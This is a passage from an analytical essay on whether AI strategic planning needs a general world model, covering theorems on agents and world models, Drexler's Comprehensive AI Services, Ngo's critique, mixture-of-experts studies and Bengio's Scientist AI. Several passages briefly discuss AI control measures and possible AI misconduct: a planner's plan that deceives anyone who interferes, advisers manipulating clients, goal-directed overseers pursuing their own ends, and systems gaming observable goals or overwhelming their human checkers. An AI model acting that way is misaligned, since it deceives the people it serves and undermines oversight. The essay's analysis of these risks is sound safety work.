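The result about one-step goals also helps explain the weakness of a more famous theorem, from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible always responds to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this deterministic rule as a model, but the rule may prescribe the same response to every state. A wedge, for example, holds a door open whichever way the wind blows, without predicting anything. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know*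 (2026) connects this weakness to short horizons, because a constant response can be enough for immediate control but fails when an agent has to coordinate several steps.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each length, and queried them about goals up to depth 600. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average. The mean error fell from 0.17 for the least-trained agents at depth 10 to 0.03 for the most-trained agents at depth 200. With more training, agents could handle deeper goals at an average failure rate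 of 4%, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as the theorem's error limit does.

However, these agents learned an explicit model from their experience and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model that the designers built in, but not that an agent built without one would develop one. Deeper goals also eventually stopped reducing the error, which for the most-trained agents was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 from depth 200 to depth 600. The remaining error probably came from the agents' models, which only more training could improve.

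### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

Real planners don't see everything, and some choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

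More surprisingly, the result about hidden states implies that even an agent that sees nothing must encode the transition probabilities if it meets the requirement. Such an agent can meet the requirement because the test goals have no deadline. If it wanders at random, it will return to the right state as often as necessary, so only the opening bet requires knowledge. The agent may achieve its goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if delay were penalized.

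The goals also have to refer to the true state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may not need to know that state. In the port example, "keep the hospitals supplied with power" is a goal about the true state, while "keep every light on the control panel green" is about observations. If designers judge a system only by the panel, it may learn what keeps the lights green without learning anything about the hospitals.

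Nayebi concludes more modestly that good performance on tasks with hidden states requires memory, because the agent has to distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. Good performance doesn't identify the true hidden process, since different processes can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. The two results are compatible because Nayebi's tests concern observations and Cifuentes's goals concern true states. Nayebi also requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals, which is more realistic than a guarantee for every goal. He adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

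The original proof also assumes that the agent can handle goals with more alternatives than necessary. The goal "at most five of ten trucks arrive", for example, covers 638 different orders of success and failure. Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as "three arrivals in a row or five failures in a row". The main theorem therefore doesn't require an agent to be good at very complicated goals before its choices reveal a model.

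In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to a uniform guarantee. They prove that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can add up over a long plan. If an agent performs one step at 99% of the best possible success rate and has to repeat it 100 times, its overall chance of success falls to 37% of the best possible.

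They propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that isolate a single transition. Success at a long task often depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in or submitting a form on a website, and an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't affect its task. For P = 0.5, 50 trials and δ = 0.1, their method limits the error to about 0.04, compared with 0.07 from Richens and colleagues' formula for the same number of trials.

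This is a more believable picture of a capable agent, and it weakens the case for a general model because the agent only needs accurate knowledge of the transitions its goals depend on. However, the certification procedure takes the true probability of the transition as an input. An examiner can therefore use it to check whether an agent understands a bottleneck people have already identified, but not to discover that a plan for trucks depends on the diesel reserve.

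### Changed environments and causal knowledge

The main theorem concerns new goals in an environment whose rules stay the same, but when a port closes, the rules change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that have to cope with such changes. It shows that an agent that does well across a wide enough range of them must have learned an approximately correct *causal* model, which represents what causes what.

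Richens and colleagues explain why adapting to new rules takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, if low fuel stocks always go with high fuel prices, a planner working under the existing rules only needs to predict how its actions will affect the pair. The transition probabilities are enough for this, but they don't show whether stocks affect prices or prices affect stocks within the same time step. That matters if the government caps the price. The cap will help restore stocks if high prices were leading dealers to sell them off, but not if low stocks were causing the high prices. A planner that can't tell these cases apart may do well under the existing rules and then fail when they change.

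Nayebi shows that an agent can have good causal knowledge of this type and perform perfectly on all the test goals without encoding what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose each of two roads is blocked on half of all days. A planner can know both probabilities and still not know whether the other road was open on the day its trucks got stuck on one road.

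The 2024 theorem is closer to open-ended planning than the later one about goals, but *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem treats the agent as if someone had told it which environment it is in. That isn't true in the port example. The paper studies agents that have to work this out from experience. Suppose two port closures look the same on the first morning, but one country has plenty of diesel and should use trucks, while the other has almost none and should use rail. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both cases, its memory must differ between them by the time it has to choose. If trucks were a good choice in both countries, its memory wouldn't have to differ.

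This supports a limited version of the claim that anything may turn out to matter. An agent has to track the facts that would change its decision, and it can ignore the rest. Telling two situations apart also requires much less than having a model of either. To recover the transition probabilities from an agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of test goals.

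### What the theorems imply for an integrator

The theorem guarantees a model only of the environment in which the agent's goals lie, so an integrator needs a *general* model only if it has to perform well on goals across many domains. Supporters of a general integrator could reply that this is what open-ended planning means, because nobody knows beforehand which goals will arise in a crisis. That fairly describes a permanent emergency staff that has to handle whatever comes up. But a government that wants one good plan for one closed port needs much less, and the theorem doesn't apply to a single success.

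How much a general model adds to several separate ones depends on how the domains interact. An environment with only 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, so no planner could store every transition separately. But if freight and law had no effect on each other, a model of freight and a model of law would together model both completely. Nayebi reports a related result, that sets of tasks that divide into separate blocks favour agents whose internal information is similarly divided.

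The theorem also applies to any architecture, because it defines an agent as a rule that turns a history and a goal into an action. Four tools and an official who combines their results fit this definition. If the group met the requirement, an examiner could question it as a whole and recover the same model, even if each member had only a small part of it. Richens and colleagues see this as useful for safety, because overseers could use the extracted model to check the agent's plans. The theorem is compatible with both sides' positions on the integrator, because the information must be somewhere in the system but need not all be in one part.

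It does count against some interfaces. The examiner recovers the model from the group's choices, so information that cannot affect those choices isn't part of that model. In the port example, the truck schedule would be the same if the diesel reserve were twice as large, so the group can't be reliable on goals that depend on diesel, no matter how good the grid scheduler is. The argument from relevance also counts against these interfaces.

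The theorem's assumptions fit some kinds of planning much better than others. The proof requires the agent to return to the same state and repeat an action many times while the probabilities of each outcome stay the same. Trucks make the same trip repeatedly, but a government can't repeatedly fight the same war from the same starting position, and its rivals would change their behaviour after the first. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need even more knowledge in more realistic environments. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it for environments with irreversible steps.

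They also point out that if nobody can feasibly learn how an environment works, no agent can guarantee good performance on deep goals there, and agents will have to learn partly as they act. A new strategic situation may well be such an environment. If so, a general integrator couldn't guarantee good performance on deep goals either, and the practical question would be whether narrow tools would do even worse, which the theorems don't address.

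### Evidence from trained networks

An agent can encode a model without using it to plan, and Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show whether an agent plans with the model it encodes. In principle, a table listing the right action for every goal and history would pass the examiner's test without simulating anything. Such a table would be too large to build, since by Cifuentes's count the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Practical agents need something more compact, and a model combined with a planning procedure is an obvious candidate. Richens and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid the problem of learning a model by leaving it out of the design, although Rodney Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model might suggest they can.

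Zhu explains how language models could acquire such knowledge without being explicitly trained for it. Because text describes events, actions and their consequences, predicting the next word can mean predicting what someone will do, what an action will lead to, or which action produced a change. This makes implicit world models likely, but researchers have to examine a trained network to find out what it has learned.

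One method is to train a small separate program, called a *probe*, to read facts from a network's internal activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network had seen only sequences of moves, yet the probe could recover which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. Richens and colleagues caution that a probe needs training, so it may be unclear whether the information comes from the network or the probe. The change in predicted moves partly addresses this concern. Richens and colleagues also note that representing the current state falls short of predicting how it will change.

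*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of planning. The agent it studies plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's designers had given it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues found internal representations of where the agent would later move and which way it would push the boxes. Editing these representations changed what the agent did, so the agent used them to choose its actions.

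So information about the future did guide that agent's behaviour. But the agent plays only Sokoban, which shows that a narrow system can plan, even if nobody designed it to. It isn't evidence that planning within one domain requires or produces knowledge of others.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution about implicit models. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths well. But when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. They concluded that networks like this one can learn shortcuts for a particular task instead of the underlying law.

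This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The orbit network makes predictions and doesn't pursue goals, and the world model in the theorem is only a set of transition probabilities, which can be accurate without any general law behind them. The difference matters for open-ended planning because a correct law, unlike a list of familiar transitions, also gives predictions for states the planner has never met. An integrator could have an accurate model of how the country runs with its main port open and still have no basis for predicting what will happen if the port closes.

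## The case for narrow services joined by fixed interfaces

The theorems about capable agents allow a planning system to spread its knowledge over many parts. Advocates of narrow services go further and argue that such a system can plan well even if no part understands the whole, because the parts of most complex systems need to exchange very little information. Drexler has developed this argument in the most detail for AI, but the underlying idea comes from Herbert Simon.

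### Parts that interact weakly

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. Over a short period, each part behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over a longer period, the others affect it only through totals or averages. Simon's example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room soon evens out, and then the rooms slowly converge. To predict that slow convergence, an engineer needs only the average temperature of each room.

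In the port example, suppose the country has 400,000 litres of diesel to last ten days. The truck schedule uses 40,000 litres a day and the generators need 15,000. Either plan is feasible alone, but together they need 550,000 litres. An integrator can resolve this using the two daily totals and the stock, without a map of the roads or a list of power plants. It limits the trucks to 25,000 litres a day and leaves the router to choose which journeys to drop. If most strategic problems were like this, the integrator could be a very simple program.

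Simon also gave a reason to expect nearly decomposable systems to be common. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches with 1,000 parts, and whose unfinished work falls apart whenever a customer interrupts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and then joins them. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, he completes about 90% of the subassemblies he starts. The other adds all 1,000 parts in one run, and only about four attempts in 100,000 succeed. Complex things that survive long enough to be studied will therefore tend to consist of stable parts.

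This explains why economies and machines are structured as they are, but a crisis can change that structure. While tankers kept arriving, the trucks and generators hardly affected each other, and a designer studying the country then would have been right to leave diesel out of both interfaces. After the port closed, the trucks and generators affected each other strongly.

### Competence in organisations

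Drexler argues that organisations already have superhuman competence. By dividing knowledge and labour, a large company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. He says this works partly because fields such as organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend very little on one another, so people can learn them in parallel. Merging the daily work of these fields would bring little benefit, even for workers with unlimited memory and attention. Coordinating them, for example to build and run a chemical plant, takes knowledge that overlaps only slightly with the knowledge inside each field. In his view, a single opaque system that ran the plant would hide this structure without removing it, because it would have to divide the work internally in much the same way.

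The point about coordination matters most for the integrator, and it is partly right, because whoever resolves the diesel conflict doesn't need to know how to route a truck. But the integrator can share little of the specialists' knowledge and still need a lot of its own. The head of a chemical plant may know hardly any chemistry and still need to know about suppliers, strikes, regulators, floods and the neighbours. That knowledge is different from the chemist's and may well be broader.

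Every member of an organisation also has a general understanding of the world, which a collection of narrow tools lacks. An accountant who notices a strange fuel bill can mention it to a colleague, even if that isn't in her job description. So organisations are good evidence that a group can act competently when no member has all the expertise, but much weaker evidence that the members could all be narrow or could manage with fixed interfaces. Drexler calls the competence of organisations a truism and mentions Adam Smith's pin-makers, but he cites no studies of how much a coordinator has to know.

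### A planning system in stages

Drexler's most concrete proposal is a design for AI systems that do engineering. He treats engineering design as an example of planning, because it also relates limited means to ends. The work goes through these stages:

1. *Conversation.* A service talks with the client, using words, sketches and references to earlier designs, and produces an informal description of what the client wants.
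2. *Specification.* Another service translates this description into formal objectives and constraints, which the client can refine over several rounds.
3. *Generate and test.* The core of the system proposes candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. The constraints include tacit and general ones that no client would think to state.
4. *Library.* The system stores new designs in an abstract, indexed form so that later projects can build on them.

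Besides these four, some services develop and upgrade the design system itself, and others screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones. Experience with the designs that people use informs later work. Drexler thinks real systems would divide the work more finely, since designing an integrated circuit takes different methods from designing an aircraft frame. He also points out that human engineers already organise design in roughly these stages.

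No component in this design has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. The safety case for fixed interfaces is that they also give developers ways to control a system whose inner workings they don't understand. Developers can ration the information a component receives, limit its size, reset it so that it retains nothing, or train it on a restricted set of examples. They can also test each component separately and use independent services to look for flaws in its proposals. If the search in stage 3 receives only a formal specification, for example, overseers know what information it has received about the client and the world.

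Drexler's design is less strict than one with fixed interfaces throughout. Stage 1 uses ordinary language, which can carry any content, and stage 2 has to accept whatever stage 1 produces.

Suppose the minister in the port example tells the conversational service to keep food and medicine moving while the port is shut. The specification service turns this into tonnes per day, road capacities, border-crossing times and legal limits. The core then generates thousands of truck schedules, simulates each one and returns the best. If neither the specification nor the simulator includes the diesel stock, none of the schedules will account for how much fuel is available. A more powerful search makes this problem worse, because it finds schedules that move more goods by burning more fuel. The specification stage therefore has to identify the diesel stock as a constraint, unless the simulator's builders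 already included it.

Some of the other components could act as safeguards. A general constraint that no plan may use more of anything than exists would catch the diesel shortage, provided the simulator reports everything a plan consumes. Like a register of physical stocks, though, it would miss the call-up of the army reservists. The library might contain a plan from an earlier border closure that includes a fuel budget. A critic that only checks for what could stop the trucks would quickly identify fuel. Drexler also proposes a service that predicts what people would approve or disapprove of. It would flag a plan that leaves hospitals without power, but only after another component had predicted the power loss, which depends on diesel rather than on people's preferences.

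The critic and the approval model could also catch the call-up, but only because they contain broad knowledge. Drexler would train the approval model on news, history, fiction, law and philosophy. His architecture therefore still needs broad knowledge but confines it to components with bounded tasks, so a system with knowledge of armies, hospitals and fuel is used only to find faults in a plan.

### Finding the right service, or building it

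The design system has a fixed set of stages, but a planner in a new situation may need a tool that nobody connected to it beforehand. Drexler proposes treating every task as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks are close together. Each service covers a region of this space, and broader services cover larger regions. To find help with a task, the system looks for the services whose regions are nearest to it.

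Neural networks already do something similar. They represent an image, a sentence or a product as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and learn to give similar items similar embeddings. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Searching for similar embeddings is fast enough to be practical. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

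An invented example shows what the method can and can't do. Suppose each embedding has three numbers, which measure how much a task involves freight, energy and law. The freight router is at (1, 0, 0), the grid scheduler at (0, 1, 0) and the legal checker at (0, 0, 1). The table gives each tool's similarity to two descriptions of the minister's task. The first, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), describes a freight problem, and the second, (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), describes a freight problem that needs fuel.

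| Tool | Described as freight | Described as freight that needs fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Freight router | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Grid scheduler | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Legal checker | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If the system consults every tool with a similarity above 0.3, it consults the grid scheduler only under the second description. The matching needs no knowledge of ports or diesel, which supports the view that an integrator can be simple. But the result depends on an embedding that already reflects the connection between freight and fuel. A network trained on a wide range of past tasks might well have learned this connection, in which case the broad knowledge is in the component that computes the embedding.

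Some tasks will fall in gaps between tiles, which Drexler would fill with services that create services. One kind has learned how to train new models quickly for tasks of a certain type, and he pictures it as a large tile that is slow and resource-intensive the first time anyone uses it. Still broader research services would search through possible architectures, training methods and data. Like other high-level services, these would delegate most of their work to narrower ones.

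This approach has two problems for a government with a closed port. A new service needs training data, and there is little data about a new situation. The system also can't discover a gap until it receives a task. If someone asks for a fuel-allocation plan and no tool covers it, the system finds the gap and the development services can start work. In the port example nobody asks, so the system doesn't discover the gap.

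### General intelligence without a single agent

A service that can develop any missing service sounds like a general intelligence, and Drexler agrees that the whole system is one. He calls his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) and writes that "the 'C' in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the 'G' in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But he rejects the assumption that general intelligence has to take the form of a single agent with its own goals. He argues that the two models contain the same functions but arrange them differently. The functions are separate and visible in CAIS, while an AGI agent contains them all in one system that both develops new abilities and uses them.

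Drexler would also divide the service that develops other services, so that no single part needs every competence. Its work includes interpreting requests, asking for clarification, suggesting implementations, building and testing systems, and monitoring them in use. This division answers the objection that his proposal relies on a hidden all-purpose agent. But if CAIS can by definition do whatever an AGI could do, nobody can refute it by naming a task that services can't perform. Drexler says as much when he writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible. The definition therefore can't settle whether the integrator needs a general world model. That depends on whether the division is feasible, and interpreting a request in an unprecedented crisis may be the hardest part to make narrow.

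Readers of the report raised a different worry in online discussion, that someone could create an agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving both access to the internet. A defender of the model replied that both services could be bounded. The planner would run for an hour and return a plan, the executor would carry out the next step, and neither would have any further goal. A critic answered that a bounded planner asked to cure cancer could still return a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might interfere. The defender conceded this, but said the dangerous part would now be in a plan that people can read and check before anyone acts on it.

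Drexler deals with part of this worry by changing the adviser's objective. Suppose an adviser can propose plan A, worth 10 to the client if adopted, or plan B, worth 6. The client has a 50% chance of accepting A and a 95% chance of accepting B. An adviser built to maximise results in the world recommends B, because 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. It would also gain from any trick that makes the client more likely to accept. An adviser built to maximise the value of a plan *given that the client adopts it* recommends A, because 10 is more than 6. It gains nothing from manipulating the client, because the chance of acceptance doesn't affect its score.

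Drexler doubts that anyone would give a single planner the task of curing cancer. Biomedical research includes developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells and treating patients, and different systems could do each of these. Other systems would allocate money by comparing competing proposals, with oversight from regulators, physicians and patients. This suggests that an integrator that only chooses between plans written by others can know less than a planner, as long as the proposals include honest and comparable estimates of their costs and benefits. In the port example, though, the freight proposal would have included no estimate of its effect on the hospitals.

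Even so, Drexler doesn't claim a sharp line between services and agents. He warns that closely coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he calls for more study of when this happens. The exchange about plan makers also doesn't settle whether open-ended planning requires a general world model, because both sides assumed a component that can plan for any task it is given, which amounts to an integrator.

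### Tasks that don't divide cleanly

Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) criticizes the division into services. Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

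His main example is writing his own comments. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time, and that impression, drawn from conversations, essays and years of background knowledge, changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. In Simon's terms, the interaction between the two parts is as strong as the interaction inside them, so passing a short list of totals between them would not be enough. Parts of strategy are more like writing these comments than like running a chemical plant. A government's view of what a hostile neighbour wants may affect which roads it uses, what it announces and how much fuel it holds back, and each of those choices may change the neighbour's behaviour.

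Ngo accepts that an advanced AI may have modules, but he objects to modules whose roles and interfaces people have to specify, or even understand. He expects these to perform worse than modules that a system learns for itself, because people don't know the best internal structure. He cites *end-to-end training*, in which developers adjust a whole system at once for its final result. By 2019, this method was already outperforming designs made of hand-specified parts. He adds that without the requirement that each service have a known task, the lobes of the human brain would count as services too.

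Drexler's partial reply is that broad capability involves many different tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs, so there is no single end to train towards. This was more convincing in 2019. Since then, training on one objective, predicting text, has produced individual networks that can translate, program and give medical advice. Another reader of the report had predicted more cautiously that structured systems would be the first to manage each difficult task, then give way to integrated ones as data and computing power grew. On this view, structured systems would always have a place, but only at the edge of what is currently possible. Strategy in a new situation may stay at that edge for some time.

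Ngo also argues that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different jobs. If many services need the same faculties too, it would be more efficient to build them once, in one system that can pick up new tasks quickly. Services can share these needs even in a nearly decomposable system. For example, a router and a price forecaster can have weakly related outputs and still both need arithmetic, geography and the ability to read a report.

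Ngo's last objection bears most directly on the integrator. He writes that combining even a full set of bounded modules to perform well on new tasks seems to need "a broad understanding of the world". An overseer trained to do this would also need long training episodes, because it has to carry out and monitor complex plans, and a goal-directed overseer could use the modules for its own ends. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. If so, he says, they disagree about how competitive such a divided overseer would be. The dispute then concerns the cost and competitive readings of "requires" rather than the logical one, so experiments would help settle it more than definitions would.

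### Division of labour inside neural networks

Drexler offers some experimental evidence that even a seemingly indivisible task can be divided. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues built a translation system with a *mixture of experts*. A layer of such a network contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each fragment of text to a few of them. The system's thousands of experts had identical architectures and no assigned roles, but during training they specialised in particular aspects of grammar and meaning. Drexler expects that the incentive to specialise will grow as tasks become broader and less tightly coupled.

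Many large language models now use this design, so researchers have been able to study what the experts do. Drexler's case would be helped most if experts specialised by domain, with one for law, say, and another for chemistry. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe this as a leading hypothesis and report that attempts to interpret experts by assuming it have mostly failed. They propose that each expert handles a collection of small, unrelated patterns. To take an invented example, one expert might respond to French verb endings, closing brackets and the names of rivers. Explanations built on this idea predicted the routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with about 65% higher accuracy than earlier explanations based on word statistics.

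Other recent work also finds little specialisation by domain. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) notes that counting how often the router picks an expert for legal or medical text can mislead, because a picked expert may contribute almost nothing. It instead measures each expert's contribution to each feature of the text, and finds that the experts in the model it studies specialise by fine-grained feature rather than by domain. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts perform specific linguistic and semantic operations. This is a neater division of labour than *RouterInterp* describes, but both accounts rule out an expert for law.

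*MoE Lens* (2026) finds some domain specialisation in certain models, and mentions an earlier model, Monet, whose very large number of experts included some for chemical compounds, electromagnetism and diseases. But it also finds that the models rely mainly on a few experts, while the rest contribute very little to the final prediction. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls such a small group of heavily used experts a "standing committee" that serves every domain.

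Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* why the pattern is so hard to interpret. The router is only a linear map, a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text at that point. It therefore sends texts with similar internal representations to similar experts, so the specialisation comes from the representation rather than the routing. In the deeper layers of the models they studied, unrelated inputs activated nearly the same experts.

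So these experts aren't narrow tools in the sense the integrator needs. Nobody specified what each expert does, and it's hard to describe even after training. Its interface is a long list of numbers that can carry almost any content, and the meaning of those numbers emerged as all the experts trained together. An engineer couldn't remove the expert for river names and sell it as a service. The evidence supports the learned, opaque division of labour that Ngo expected.

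Part of it favours Drexler, since a router as simple as a linear map can assign work within a system. But the router can be this simple because the rest of the network first computes a rich representation of the text. Likewise, in the invented task-matching example, the trivial comparison works only if the embedding already links freight to fuel.

### How Drexler's view has changed

In 2019 Drexler wrote that it was difficult to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean across the whole range of human knowledge. Language models have made it much easier to imagine. By 2023 he had acknowledged that a single general technology was providing many of the services he had expected from specialised systems. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a unified system would be more complex to build, though he didn't think it was decisive. He drew a new principle from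 it, that general capabilities can support focused roles, since developers can adapt one broad model to many jobs with further training or instructions.

Drexler's later essays build on that principle. *The Resource Frame* (2025) describes AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct, rather than as an entity with wishes. Drexler wrote *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an undated essay summarising two years of this work, with help from the language model Claude in late 2025 or later. It proposes "agency architectures" modelled on how institutions handle large projects. AI systems compete to write plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with set budgets, and monitoring leads to revisions. Drexler notes that spacecraft reach the Moon even though no single person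 understands everything about them.

Drexler sees current practice as moving in this direction, because systems with many components have become dominant and orchestrating them has become a central problem. That fairly describes how companies build products. It is weaker evidence that the components are narrow, since a general language model often does the orchestrating, as in the financial-report example from Tomašev and colleagues.

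Drexler's conclusion about safety has hardly changed since 2019. He still holds that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent with open-ended goals, but his argument now depends much less on narrow competence. In the later essays, the assignment is narrow, with a defined scope, a budget and an end, while the system that carries it out may be superhuman in any role, including planning. Someone who believes the integrator needs a general world model could accept nearly all of this. The systems that compete to write the plans can know as much about the world as their builders can teach them, and Drexler doesn't argue that they could do the job with less.

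## Positions that accept part of each side

Several researchers grant that good planning takes broad knowledge, but deny that it requires a single system that knows about everything, writes the plans and pursues its own goals. Some limit the system's task but not its knowledge. Others keep a person in charge, divide the knowledge among many systems, or rely on correcting mistakes instead of foreseeing them. These researchers differ on which can be general, the knowledge, the planner or the goals.

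### Broad knowledge with a bounded task

Drexler argues that a system with a well-bounded task can safely know a great deal. His example is a single network that Google trained to translate 12 language pairs. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations in the network, whatever their language. It had learned something about meaning in general, but it still only translated. Nobody had to define translation formally, because the training data and the scoring set the limits of the task.

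He also expects systems to perform worse if their knowledge is divided by field. A module that translates chemistry textbooks should do better if it can draw on one trained on mathematics, so he thinks developers will choose soft boundaries, and will do so for efficiency rather than to restrict what any part can do. His position combines general knowledge with narrow goals.

The main difficulty is that planning may not be similar enough to translation. Drexler leaves open how many tasks fit the pattern. He thinks driving cars and designing a city's transport system do, but that the same knowledge would be enormously risky in a company run by AI with no aim except profit. Strategy falls somewhere between these cases. A bilingual reader can check a translation before anyone uses it, whereas the quality of a plan for the closed port depends on what happens afterwards. The instruction "write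 a plan for the port" limits what the system returns, but the plan may involve fuel, the army or a neighbouring state. Bounding the task therefore narrows the system's goals without making the planner any less general.

### A model that only answers questions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set a much tighter limit. Their "Scientist AI" would have general knowledge but would only estimate probabilities. Its world model generates causal theories to explain the available observations. Its inference machine receives a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, weighting all the theories by their probability rather than relying on the likeliest one.

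Suppose, for example, that there is a 70% chance that tankers can use a smaller harbour, in which case the truck plan has a 5% chance of blacking out a hospital. If they can't, the risk is 90%. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 30.5%. A system that used only the likelier theory would report 5%, and an official who accepts risks up to 10% would approve the plan.

The official in this example can ask how likely the plan is to leave any hospital without power. She doesn't have to mention diesel, because the theories can include causes she hasn't thought of. This is a promising answer to the relevance problem as long as the model uses the right knowledge, but the car-wash tests showed that language models often don't.

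Bengio and colleagues think an agent must combine intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to be dangerous. The Scientist AI would have intelligence, but very little ability to act and no goals. An ideal version could not choose its answers to steer events, because each question has one correct probability given the theories. It could also make forecasts for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist. A forecast of panic buying, for instance, would then leave out any panic that the forecast itself might cause. Real networks would only approximate this ideal, and Bengio and colleagues consider handling the resulting errors an important part of their research plan.

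However, a system that only judges plans needs something else to propose them. If a government can adopt or reject each of ten measures, there are 1,024 possible plans. A short program could query the Scientist AI about every plan and return the best. The program would contain no information about ports, but together with the Scientist AI it would be a general planner. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could turn their system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding back what happens after each action. They discuss this as misuse that security measures, law and technical safeguards have to prevent. But a well-meaning government in a crisis would also ask what to do, act on the answer, report the result and ask again. Officials could still refuse a step, which is a real protection, but the process would be general planning.

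The proposal works best as a *guardrail*, where the Scientist AI estimates the chance that another system's plan will cause harm and blocks the plan if the chance is too high. The freight router could stay narrow, since it would only have to supply a plan worth checking.

### People who choose among plans

Drexler proposes that AI systems suggest strategies and that people choose among them. His best argument is that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so leaders gain little by letting the system choose. He points to US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades even though it provides for very fast counterstrikes.

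Whether a human decision-maker integrates the tools' outputs depends on what they give her. If an official receives a truck schedule, a power-grid plan and a legal verdict and works out how they fit together, she supplies the general world model and the tools can stay narrow. If she receives three finished national plans, the system that wrote them has already combined areas such as freight and fuel. The machine then contains the general knowledge and the general planner, and she mainly supplies the goals, such as how many hours of blackout she would accept to keep food moving. Drexler's account of strategic choice is closer to this second arrangement, so it is more relevant to who holds authority than to whether the tools can be narrow.

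The number of options is one problem. Drexler suggests comparing plans by *Pareto* criteria, which discard a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This works well with few criteria. If 1,000 plans have independent random scores on two criteria, seven or eight survive on average. With five criteria, about 157 survive, and criteria that conflict, such as speed and fuel use, leave even more. A minister can't read 157 plans, and shortening the list well requires judging what matters.

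Time pressure also makes it harder for people to check plans. Drexler writes that a leader who is short of time could scan the menu and make a "quick, gut choice". This may be good enough if every option is excellent, but a leader who chooses that way is unlikely to notice that a plan has left out the diesel. Responses she approved in advance would help most with events that somebody foresaw. Drexler expects surprises that demand an immediate, large-scale change of strategy to be rare. That seems right for a closed port, where taking an hour to think does little harm. But people can also fall behind because there is too much to check. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might try to manipulate its human checkers, or overwhelm them with so much material that verification becomes practically impossible.

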